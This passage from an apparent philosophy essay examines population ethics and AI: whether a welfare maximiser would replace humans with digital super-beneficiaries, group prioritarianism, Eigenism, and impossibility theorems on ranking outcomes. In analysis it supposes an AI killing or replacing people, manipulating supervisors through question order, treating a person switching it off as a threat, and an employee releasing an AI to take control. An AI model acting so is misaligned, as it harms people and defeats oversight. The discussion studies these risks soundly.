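The conclusion doesn't depend on any one of these suggestions, but they all assume that a computer can have welfare. Doubt about this wouldn't necessarily stop a maximiser from replacing people. Suppose digital minds, if they had welfare, would produce 1,000 times as much of it per unit of resources as humans do, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that they have it. Their expected welfare per unit of resources is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times the human figure, so the agent replaces everybody. There is then a 99% chance that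 it has filled the world with machines that feel nothing. A serious chance that the minds would suffer could reverse the decision, since their misery might be on the same scale as their happiness.

### Sharing the world with super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom separate the decision to create super-beneficiaries from the decision about how to treat them once they exist. Once they exist, a simple utilitarian has to give them everything and let humanity perish, unless people are still useful. Most other theories don't demand this, but ordinary political principles may lead to a less extreme version of this outcome. Suppose a government pays 10 million citizens a basic income of $1,000 each, or $10 billion a month. If 990 million digital minds then appear with an equal claim, everyone gets $10 a month. That may be plenty for a digital mind, but it won't feed a person. The digital minds would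 also have 99% of the votes.

A government could favour humans over digital minds, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They find it easier to defend limiting how quickly digital minds reproduce, because people would probably accept limits on their own reproduction if a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would lose only about 0.01% of the best possible outcome. Humans might still get at least 90% of what they would want from having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that a tiny share would far exceed what people have now. Anyone who is unsure which moral theory is right, or wants to avoid a conflict, has good reason to accept this compromise.

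A maximiser of total welfare has no such reason to compromise, because it would rather give digital minds 100% of resources than 99.99%. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If so, reserving 0.01% for humans could mean about 10^54 fewer digital people. The agent would keep to the compromise only if something forced it to. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that the harder task is to make the arrangement last once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. But this means designing new minds so that they will consent, and Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether that would be acceptable.

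### Replacing one person at a time

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a way to hold that only welfare matters without having to accept the end of humanity. To make the problem as hard as possible, he assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. He then considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, which holds that replacing one happy human with ten such beings always makes a population better.

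Applying the principle once to a population of 100 humans leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries. After 99 more steps, there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. Under the principle, each step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, so the last population is better than the first and every mixture in between. Anyone who wants to keep some humans therefore has to reject the principle.

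This is difficult because most population axiologies, the theories that rank outcomes with different numbers of people, imply it. The table shows scores for three populations if each human has a welfare of 1 and each super-beneficiary has 100.

| Theory | 100 humans | 99 humans and 10 super-beneficiaries | 1,000 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
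| Prioritarian (sum of square roots) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Critical-level (sum of welfare above 0.5) | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |
| Total, with each being's welfare capped at 1 | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but this doesn't protect humans from being replaced, because it weights each being's welfare separately and every new super-beneficiary still adds a positive amount to the total. The cap, which stops a super-beneficiary from counting for more than a happy human, doesn't help either, because ten super-beneficiaries still count for more than one human. A critical-level theory counts a life as good only if its welfare is above a threshold. It could reject the replacement by setting the threshold above the super-beneficiaries' welfare, but it would then also count every human life as bad and favour extinction.

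### Theories that count only harms and benefits to someone

Person-affecting theories are better at ruling out replacement. On a strong version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. The ten new beings don't gain by existing, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed to be worse off, so replacing a human with them isn't an improvement. On a weak version, benefits to particular people are just one consideration, which a large enough gain in total welfare may outweigh, so the replacement could still count as an improvement.

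Under the strong version, though, replacing humanity doesn't make the world worse, and the two outcomes can't be equally good either. Suppose they were equally good, and one super-beneficiary then became happier. The improved world would be better than the human one, although nobody would be better off in it than in the human one, which contradicts the theory. Hong concludes that a strong person-affecting theorist has to treat populations with different members as incomparable.

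This causes problems in more ordinary cases. Hong uses a version of an example from Parfit, in which conserving natural resources gives both the present population and future people a welfare of 100. Exploiting the resources raises the present population's welfare to 110 but gives future people only 50. The choice also changes who is born, so the future people with 50 would never have existed if the resources had been conserved. On the strong version, exploitation isn't worse, because it harms nobody, and most people would find that hard to accept.

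### Priority for groups

Hong borrows the prioritarian's curve but applies it to groups instead of individuals. The score for a world with humans and super-beneficiaries is

O = g(total welfare of humans) + g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries)

where g rises more slowly as a group's welfare increases. He calls the theory group prioritarianism. One of his examples is a new shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans 1 unit of welfare each per year but wipe out 100 polar bears who would otherwise have 5 units each. The mall produces 1,000 units and the bears only 500, yet many people would protect the bears. One could explain this by saying that biodiversity has value in itself. Hong explains it as fairness to a badly off group, so he can continue to count only welfare.

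To see how the theory would divide the world, suppose humans get x% of resources and super-beneficiaries get y%, and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient. If g is a square root, the agent maximises

√x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100

At the best split, moving a tiny amount from one group to the other makes no difference, so the two terms must have equal slopes:

1/(2√x) = √1,000/(2√y)

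Squaring both sides gives y = 1,000x, so x is 100/1,001, or about 0.1%. If g is a logarithm instead, the slopes are 1/x and 1/y, so each group gets half. Efficiency then makes no difference, just as a change of units makes none.

Hong works out the square-root and logarithm cases. The same method gives the other rows in the table.

| Curve applied to each group's welfare | Human share if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
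|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fourth root | 9% | 4% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |
| Minus 1/welfare | 97% | 99% |

Hong points out that a square-root curve with 10,000-fold efficiency gives exactly Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But the humans' share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything depending on the curve, and the theory doesn't determine which curve is right.

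A square root would also give people very little protection from a maximiser. With 1,000-fold efficiency, the best split scores about 316.4 and a world without humans about 316.2, so keeping humanity raises the score by only 0.05%. If the agent thought people had more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruining everything, for example by building a hostile rival, it would expect a higher score without them. In Hong's sequence, which starts with 100 humans, the 0.1% share that the best split gives to humans is a tenth of a person, so an agent following the square-root rule would replace all 100. A logarithm protects people much better, because an agent maximising it would never let their welfare fall to zero.

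### Objections to group prioritarianism

The theory's results depend on who belongs to which group. If everyone is in a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone is in the same group, it can become total utilitarianism. Both of these views favour replacing people. Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps to explain large differences in welfare, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries does, but he admits that he has no complete account. He thinks we should use our judgements about fair distribution to help decide which groups count, much as the philosopher David Lewis used judgements about particular "what if" statements to decide which possible worlds are similar to ours.

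This is a reasonable way to develop a philosophical theory, but it weakens the argument for human survival. Someone who doubts that humans deserve a share as a group can also doubt that they are a relevant group. It also leaves programmers without a definition of a relevant group, and an agent could exploit a bad one. Suppose a society has 1,000 units of welfare and counts as a single group, for a score of √1,000, or about 31.6. If people start oppressing the bald half, the society may then count as two groups with 500 and 499 units, and the score rises to about 44.7.

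Hong avoids this result by treating outcomes with different groups as incomparable, so creating a group through oppression isn't an improvement. It isn't worse either, which he admits is unsavoury. The same rule means nobody has a reason to create the first super-beneficiary. But someone might replace each human with ten super-beneficiaries that form a new group of their own, and under the theory this wouldn't be worse. Hong answers that people can't really do this, because they would have to give every batch completely different social treatment.

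Another objection comes from Parfit's criticism of theories that maximise average welfare. If the ancient Egyptians were happy enough, having children today would lower the average across history, so couples would need to know how well ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have children. Under group prioritarianism, the same history could determine whether giving a chocolate bar to an Egyptian does more good than giving it to a non-Egyptian. Hong accepts this, since arguments for reparations also rely on what happened to a group in the past. He adds that his theory at least never implies that a group makes things worse by continuing to exist.

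Hong finds a third case much more worrying. A handful of royals live splendidly, while an astronomically large population has lives barely worth living but, because of its size, more welfare in total. The theory may then prefer creating one more royal, with a merely okay life, to doubling the welfare of everyone among the masses. When measuring a group's welfare, Hong could give the average more weight as the group grows, but he says this has its own problems. He could also accept the result. Humans are few compared with insects, so a rule that always helped the masses might give insects everything. But humans are also the masses compared with super-beneficiaries, and would get nothing under a rule that always helped the few.

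Hong acknowledges that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". He shows that a theory that counts only welfare can favour keeping humanity alive. But people who don't already want that outcome have little reason to choose this theory over a simpler one.

### Killing people and not creating them

Hong compares a sequence of populations without specifying how one turns into the next. An agent might kill people and use their resources for super-beneficiaries. People might stop having children, or an agent might give new digital minds the resources that would have supported future humans. Killing has no special weight in a sum of welfare. If a woman has 40 good years left, killing her painlessly leaves the total 40 good years lower, and so does failing to create somebody who would have had 40. In either case, enough super-beneficiaries make up for the loss. This is why Knutsson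 could turn Smart's objection against classical utilitarianism.

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications. On this view, it is wrong for an agent to kill eight billion people, but not for everyone to freely decide to have no children. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad too, because it means no more happiness, art or science. Total utilitarians usually count as further-loss theorists, but a future full of happy digital minds could make up for the losses they care about. In their sum, even the deaths of everyone now alive would be a tiny loss beside 10^58 worthwhile lives.

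People can hide this disagreement by using the word "humanity" differently. Torres quotes a definition by Bostrom that covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, and one by Greaves and MacAskill that includes non-biological descendants with comparable moral status. An AI that met these definitions could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Two people could therefore agree that preventing human extinction is vital, even though one of them would accept an outcome that kills the other.

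Hong's theory has clearer implications once super-beneficiaries exist. Since humans are already here, the possible futures contain only humans, humans and super-beneficiaries together, or super-beneficiaries after humans have died out. The human group is part of the history of all three. Under Hong's theory, the first future can't be compared with the others, but the third is worse than the second. A strong person-affecting theory can imply that killing living people is wrong, but it provides no reason to object if the human line simply ends.

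A defender of replacement may answer that each generation already dies and gives way to strangers. That is a good reason to doubt that the survival of particular people is all that matters. But parents normally raise their successors and die of unrelated causes, whereas a maximiser may kill existing people to free up resources. Someone who accepts side constraints can welcome new kinds of minds and still object to the killing.

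### People who accept replacement

Several prominent people in technology have said that AI should or may succeed humans, a view that critics call successionism. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Google co-founder Larry Page, who called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

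AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that Sutton, asked about human extinction, said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. It also quotes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement, who thinks that "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. David Krueger, an AI researcher who opposes such views, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca).

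These statements mostly appeal to evolution or intelligence, so they aren't examples of the welfare argument. Verdon could favour a universe full of brilliant machines that feel nothing, which a utilitarian would consider worthless. But neither position gives humans any special place, so if a machine has more of whatever the theory values, people can be an obstacle.

Critics can also easily attribute successionism to people who don't hold it. Torres objects to "digital eugenics" in connection with a paper on artificial descendants by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) accuses Torres of relying on too few sources and putting very different movements under one label. He also replies that he and Lavazza never advocate replacement in the paper. They imagine that extinction is imminent and irreversible, and suggest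 that leaving silicon-based successors would then be better than doing nothing. Vilaça is right that leaving successors in that case differs from advocating replacement, since a dying man may want an heir without wanting to die so that the heir can inherit. But his reply doesn't settle whether replacing people who could survive would be wrong.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that the welfare argument is already dangerous because people who sympathise with it are building AI. It says that a large fraction of people involved in AI development hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, and that many influential employees have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The essay uses "we", but *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post that recommends it, names Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for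 AI Safety, as the essay's author.

The essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but warns that they may have to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of vast numbers of happy AIs. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian employee who thinks this wastes an enormous amount of future welfare might be tempted to release an AI that could take control.

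This could happen, but there is little evidence that it is likely. The essay cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter. These are one person's estimates, and neither thinking AI would be morally superior nor having roots in effective altruism makes someone a total utilitarian. The essay doesn't quote anyone at an AI company who accepts extinction for the sake of welfare.

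A utilitarian also has her own reasons to want humans to stay in control. She may doubt that the AIs would be conscious, or fear that they would suffer. An AI that escapes control may pursue some goal unrelated to welfare, in which case both people and happy digital minds would lose. As the essay notes, however, these reasons would disappear if she became confident that the AIs were happy and shared her values.

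Its suggestion that the US government might "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats" is less convincing. The government would have to single out people for their moral beliefs, including many who would never act on the extreme conclusions. Strict controls on who can release a powerful AI would guard against the same danger and against employees with other motives. The unpopularity of a conclusion also doesn't refute the theory behind it. Many slave owners, for example, would have rejected the claim that everyone's welfare counts equally.

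### Eigenism

As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, which tells each agent to care more about those to whom it is more closely connected. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sets out the theory, so if he also wrote the essay, it recommends his own view. An agent adds up everyone's welfare after multiplying each being's welfare by its connectedness to the agent:

S = Σ over beings (connectedness × welfare)

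An egoist gives herself a connectedness weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone 1, and so would accept being replaced by any being that produced slightly more welfare. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

He measures connectedness by treating an agent's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, relationships and traits. Each being gets credit for the pieces it carries. If several beings carry the same piece, they share the credit equally:

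connectedness = Σ over shared pieces (size of piece ÷ number of beings that carry it) ÷ total size of the agent's identity

When Ana and her sister are the only people who have a memory, each gets half the credit for it, but when everyone knows a fact, each person gets almost none. Making a million copies of a mind divides its credit a million ways, so the copies can't outweigh the people Ana cares about just by being numerous. Dividing credit this way blocks one part of the argument for replacement and fits the common view that a parent may save her own child before a stranger's.

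*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026) raises several objections to Eigenism. If two people are otherwise identical and one shares Ana's favourite colour, the theory gives Ana more reason to help that one. It would also give a parent more reason to save a stranger's child than her own if the stranger's child resembled her more. The theory divides credit among copies, which seems wrong when the copies suffer. If someone is being tortured, creating a million identical victims should be a disaster, but on this theory it mostly spreads the existing concern across more victims. The post adds that some of Hendrycks's estimates, which he calls illustrative, make a person matter about 360 billion times more to herself than a foreign stranger does.

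Hendrycks could reply that the theory concerns what an agent has reason to care about, and that ordinary people do care more about those close to them. But most parents love a child for the child's own sake, and would still do so if the child turned out nothing like them. It also seems wrong that a stranger's pain should matter less because someone else has the same memories.

The post argues that Eigenism doesn't reliably prevent replacement either, since it could favour swapping everyone for new people who each resembled the agent in a different way. Hendrycks's formula gives an even simpler example. Suppose Ana has a welfare of 1 and a super-beneficiary has 100. After years of conversation, it carries 5% of the information that makes up her identity, and nobody else carries any. While both are alive, they share the credit for that 5%, so Ana's connectedness to herself is 0.975 and the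 super-beneficiary's connectedness to her is 0.025:

S = 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 100 = 3.475

If Ana dies, the super-beneficiary gets all the credit for the 5%, and S rises to 0.05 × 100 = 5. By her own eigenist standard, Ana should prefer to die even if the super-beneficiary doesn't need her resources.

Hendrycks allows that there may be better ways to measure connectedness, one of which might remove the reward for Ana's death. But if the super-beneficiary is at all connected to Ana and uses resources efficiently enough, then under the formula Ana should still hand over everything she has.

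## Can moral theory supply a consistent ranking of outcomes?

Total welfare, Hong's group scores and Hendrycks's connectedness weights can rank the same populations differently. A powerful agent must rely on some such ranking. If it cures a disease, makes houses cheaper or builds computers that run digital minds, it changes how many people will exist, and it needs a population axiology to compare the results. Any utility function that gives a number to every outcome contains one, even if the agent's designers never write it down.

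Philosophers have mostly found that every candidate ranking of outcomes conflicts with something that seems obviously true. The most famous example is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit set out in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with an excellent quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion, and slightly more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a higher total.

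Giving up the total doesn't remove the problem, because one can reach the same conclusion from principles that look much more innocent.

### A cycle of three worlds

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives a short version of Parfit's argument that works just as well with small numbers. A welfare of 0 is neutral, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| World | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
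|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| B | The same 100 people at 101, and 10,000 others at 1 | 20,100 | 1.99 |
| C | The same 10,100 people as in B, all at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

B seems better than A, because the original 100 people all gain and the other 10,000 have lives worth living. Huemer calls the principle behind this judgement Benign Addition. Some people think that those who exist in only one of the two worlds shouldn't count, but B is still better on that view, because it is better for everyone who exists in both.

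C seems better than B because the same people exist in both, and in C their welfare is higher in total and on average, and is shared equally. Huemer calls the principle behind this judgement Non-anti-egalitarianism, since one could reject it only by thinking that equality makes things worse.

But A seems better than C, because A contains 100 wonderful lives and C contains only lives barely worth living. This judgement leads people to reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

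The three judgements form a cycle, as the rankings did in Sen's story of Prude and Lewd, so no utility function can fit them all. If a function gives B a higher number than A, and C a higher number than B, then it also gives C a higher number than A. A maximiser must therefore violate at least one of the judgements, and the formula determines which.

| Score | A | B | C | Judgement it contradicts |
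|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10,000 | 20,100 | 30,300 | A is better than C |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1.99 | 3 | B is better than A |
| Sum of welfare above a critical level of 5 | 9,500 | −30,400 | −20,200 | B is better than A |
| Welfare of the best-off person | 100 | 101 | 3 | C is better than B |

Huemer argues against keeping all three judgements and doing without a utility function. He uses the money pump, a standard argument against circular preferences. An agent that plans to bring about A would pay a little to switch its plan to B, a little more to switch to C, and a little more to switch back to A. It would then have its original plan and fewer resources.

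### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The trouble isn't peculiar to these three principles. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has spent much of his career proving similar results from weaker assumptions. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Eckersley restates the theorem as a list of six unwelcome claims, and any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of them:

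- The Repugnant Conclusion.
- The Sadistic Conclusion: adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living.
- The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: for any equally happy population, some population of the same size is better although it is less equal and less happy, both in total and on average.
- Anti-Dominance: one population can be better than another of the same size although everyone in it is worse off.
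- Anti-Addition: adding some people can be bad when adding a larger group of even worse-off people would be better.
- Extreme Priority: no number of excellent lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from just above 0 to just below it.

The Sadistic Conclusion is a serious problem for formulas that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 100 people have a welfare of 100. Adding 100 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person in agony at −100 lowers it only to about 98, so an agent that maximises the average prefers to add the person in agony. The same problem arises if the agent subtracts a critical level of 5 from each person's welfare and maximises the total. Adding one person at −100 lowers the total by 105, while adding 27 people at 1 lowers it by 108, so the agent again prefers to add the person in agony.

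*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves a theorem that applies even to those who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It starts from a harsher claim, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, according to which an excellent population is worse than one that combines any number of terrible lives with enough lives barely worth living. Ranking outcomes by total welfare implies this too. If 1,000 people suffer at −100, adding 110,001 people at 1 brings the total to 10,001, which is higher than the 10,000 in world A.

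Arrhenius proves that no population axiology meets five conditions. Roughly, they are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
- A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough of the worst off to the same level.
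- There is some number of bad lives that it is never better to add than lives worth living.
- There are some excellent lives that are at least as good to add as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The last of these is slightly stronger than a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Each condition looks very hard to deny.

Arrhenius's theorem assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that one person's welfare is at least sometimes comparable with another's. It doesn't require a numerical scale of welfare. Arrhenius points out that his result is more worrying than Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining people's preferences. The usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to allow comparisons of welfare between people, but Arrhenius's theorem holds even with complete information about everybody's welfare.

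Arrhenius also assumes that one can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps, for example by shortening a life by a minute or adding a minor pain. Philosophers have begun to attack this assumption, and Thornley calls it dubious in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. If it is false, a lexical ranking, on which some lives are better than any number of certain lesser ones, could meet all of Arrhenius's conditions. But Thornley also defends an impossibility result for rankings of prospects, meaning gambles over populations, and that result doesn't need the assumption. A maximiser of expected utility has to rank gambles, so rejecting the assumption probably doesn't help its designers much.

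### What Eckersley concludes about AI

Eckersley concludes from these theorems that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as medical decision support or autonomous weapons, should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Such a function ranks every pair of outcomes, and he thinks a system that needs one suffers from an ethical "type error" because ethics doesn't provide an acceptable complete ranking.

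The theorems alone don't show that a powerful agent should not maximise total welfare. Such an agent would rank outcomes consistently, and someone who is sure that total welfare is what matters can accept the unwelcome claims that follow. Eckersley also needs the premise that people are too uncertain and divided about these principles for anyone to responsibly build one of those claims into a powerful system. That seems right at present, but more agreement among philosophers could weaken it.

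He also argues that designers can't avoid this problem by having the system learn its objective from people. Suppose supervisors compare the three worlds in pairs and choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. A reward model gives each world a single score, so it must get at least one of these choices wrong. A standard reward model turns differences in score into probabilities of preference. If the three choices appear equally often in the training data, it fits them best by giving all three worlds the same score.

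An equal score misrepresents what the supervisors think. If they were indifferent between A and C, a slight improvement to C would make them prefer it. But somebody who is torn between 100 wonderful lives and 10,100 dull ones will still be torn if the dull lives improve from 3 to 3.01. Eckersley says that existing systems treat a supervisor who can't choose as providing no information or as reporting a near tie, and neither is accurate when two values conflict.

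### At least two comparisons must stay open

Eckersley would let the system treat some outcomes as neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. He proves that in any cycle of three or more outcomes, the system must leave at least two comparisons open. Suppose the cycle ranks A above C, C above B and B above A, and the designers leave open only the comparison between A and C. The agent still ranks C above B and B above A, so by transitivity it ranks C above A, and the comparison is no longer open. The same happens if they leave open only one of the other comparisons.

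Appealing to incomparability therefore requires a larger concession than it first appears to. Someone who refuses to reject any of the principles has to stop affirming two of the three judgements, whereas someone who rejects one principle gives up only one judgement.

Designers could instead give the agent probabilities, so that it is, say, 70% sure that B is better than A. Any consistent ranking of the three worlds contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities that they are false must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/3 or more. Eckersley shows that, in general, for a cycle with n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

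Whether the agent's ranking is consistent depends on how it uses the probabilities. Suppose it thinks that total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the best-off person are equally likely to give the right ranking. Then it is two-thirds sure of each of these claims: B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. If it always chooses the option in a pair that is more likely to be better, its preferences form a cycle again. If it adds up the three scores instead, it has a strict objective, but total welfare determines the ranking because its numbers are so much larger.

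### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer thinks we should give up the judgement that A is better than C. He suggests that people compare the worlds by imagining living in each and noticing which they would prefer, which leaves out the 10,000 people who exist only in the larger one. They also can't grasp very large numbers, so a trillion modest lives don't feel much different from a billion. Parfit wasn't persuaded by the point about numbers. In his later work, he replied that we don't need to be able to picture the number to understand the belief that no number of dull lives would be better than many excellent ones.

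Many specialists now agree with part of Huemer's case. Twenty-nine researchers, including Greaves, MacAskill, Gustafsson and Ng, signed the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the main goal of research in population ethics. They say they neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself, and they disagree about why a theory need not avoid it. The statement therefore removes an automatic objection to total welfare, but it falls far short of recommending that anyone maximise it.

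One reason Zuber and colleagues list is that the enormous population may never be possible, in which case rival theories might agree about every real decision. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) considers this possibility for climate policy. Governments choosing a carbon tax can reasonably hope for such agreement. That hope is much less reasonable for an agent that can copy digital minds, because it might be able to build world C, with far more than 10,100 inhabitants. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion on Huemer's grounds also still has to decide whether to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the extra lives are supposed to make up for other people's torment.

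### Rejecting a different principle

Someone who wants to rank A above C could reject Benign Addition, but formulas that do so tend to imply the Sadistic Conclusion. A strong person-affecting view doesn't remove the conflict either. B is better than A for everyone in A, but C isn't better than A for anyone, so defenders of this view still have to explain which step from A to C fails.

Knutsson disagrees that every theory of population ethics is unsatisfactory. He points out that Arrhenius's theorems largely depend on conditions that let one person's good life make up for another's suffering, and he doesn't think a satisfactory theory has to allow this. Someone who agrees can reject the conditions without regret. An agent built on that judgement would have to avoid the pain minimiser's problem of giving a perfect score to a world where nobody can feel anything.

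Parfit himself denied that C is better than B. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he discusses a very similar case in which the welfare of the best-off falls from 200 to 2. Their world loses all its art, science and deep friendships, and he thinks this makes it worse even though welfare is higher in total and more equally distributed. That seems a good answer to the three worlds above, where the welfare of the best-off falls from 101 to 3.

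It works less well when the steps are small. In another of Parfit's cases, everyone in the first world is at 100. In the second, the same people are at 101 and a million times as many others are at 95. In the third, everyone is at 99. Nobody loses much, and a great many people gain. But if each change is an improvement, one can repeat the pattern at 98, then 97, and so on until all the lives are barely worth living.

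One might give up transitivity, so that a long series of improvements could end in something worse. An agent with a utility function couldn't do this. Arrhenius adds that it wouldn't help anyone else, because one can restate the theorems as claims about what people ought to choose. They then lead to a moral dilemma in which every available action is wrong.

### Are some populations incomparable?

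To block the argument from small steps, Parfit argued that the world at 99 is neither better nor worse than the unequal world before it, nor exactly as good. He called such outcomes "imprecisely equally good". They are common in ordinary life. For example, being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer, and also neither better nor worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the more successful writing career is clearly better than the less successful one. "Not worse than" isn't transitive, so a long series of worlds, each no worse than the last, can end in one that is much worse than the first.

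Parfit admitted that his claim about the world at 99 isn't plausible in itself, but he defended it because he found the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible.

In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius doubts that any values conflict in the small steps. The best-off people lose slightly, but a million times as many people each gain more than that, and their gains may include better art and friendships. He also describes lives that keep the best things but are only just worth living overall, because sixty splendid years are followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. A world full of these lives has lost none of its art or friendship, so Parfit's appeal to quality doesn't explain why it would be worse than a smaller, happier one.

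If Parfit accepted the Repugnant Conclusion for these lives, he would have to accept it for dull ones as well. An equally large population of people with dull lives could all be slightly better off than the people who suffer, and it is hard to deny that their world would be better.

A defender of Parfit could reply that nobody can weigh twenty years of agony against sixty splendid years so precisely. This may convince anyone who already doubts that happiness and freedom can be measured on the same scale. But the more comparisons we doubt, the fewer the agent can make. Arrhenius warns about "greedy" incomparability, the philosopher John Broome's term for incomparability that spreads far beyond the cases where people feel torn. Even if a slight loss to one person is incomparable with a slight gain to another, we should still be able to say that the gain outweighs the loss when a million people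 receive it. Since most large actions change who will exist, an agent with greedy incomparability could hardly ever rank its options.

### What should the agent do?

Suppose the designers keep the judgement that B is better than A and leave the other two comparisons undecided. The agent can rule out A when B is available, but it has no basis for choosing between B and C. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, or treat B and C as equally good.

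Treating outcomes that are hard to compare as equally good is risky when the agent can change its plans. It could switch from B to C because C isn't worse than B, and later from C to A because A isn't worse than C. It would then have moved from B to A, the one change its designers had told it was bad. It can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has passed up and refusing anything worse than one of them. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the choice, because people will be born and die in the meantime, and the resulting population may be just as hard to compare with the alternatives.

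Asking people seems better, since they at least make the decision themselves. Eckersley suggests that the agent could act when one option is more likely to be best than any other by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. However, the agent could control the answer by choosing the order of its questions. Suppose its supervisors prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent asks about A and B first and then offers the winner against C, they end up with C. If it starts with B and C, they end up with A, and if it starts with A and C, they end up with B. It should show them all the options at once, though they may still find it hard to choose.

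Eckersley hopes uncertainty would also make a powerful agent less dangerous. He conjectures that agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares the certain agents to totalitarian movements that were sure they knew how everyone should live. Both conjectures are unproven, and the exception is large. An agent that can't decide between A, B and C still needs energy and computing power to bring about any of them, so a person about to switch it off threatens all three and could fall under the exception.

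## Would it help if the agent learned human values instead of being given them?

Many people respond to examples like the tiny contented minds by saying a very intelligent agent would know what its designers meant. An agent clever enough to fill the world with such minds could surely work out that its designers didn't want them. If so, designers could give the agent a rough idea of human welfare and rely on its intelligence for the rest.

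Richard Loosemore defends a careful version of this view in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He considers an AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. It knows that people are begging it to stop, that fallible programmers wrote its goal code, and that the plan contradicts nearly everything people say about happiness. It goes ahead anyway because it treats its conclusions from that code as beyond question. Loosemore thinks that a mind so bad at handling conflicting evidence would make the same kind of error everywhere and so never become clever enough to be dangerous.

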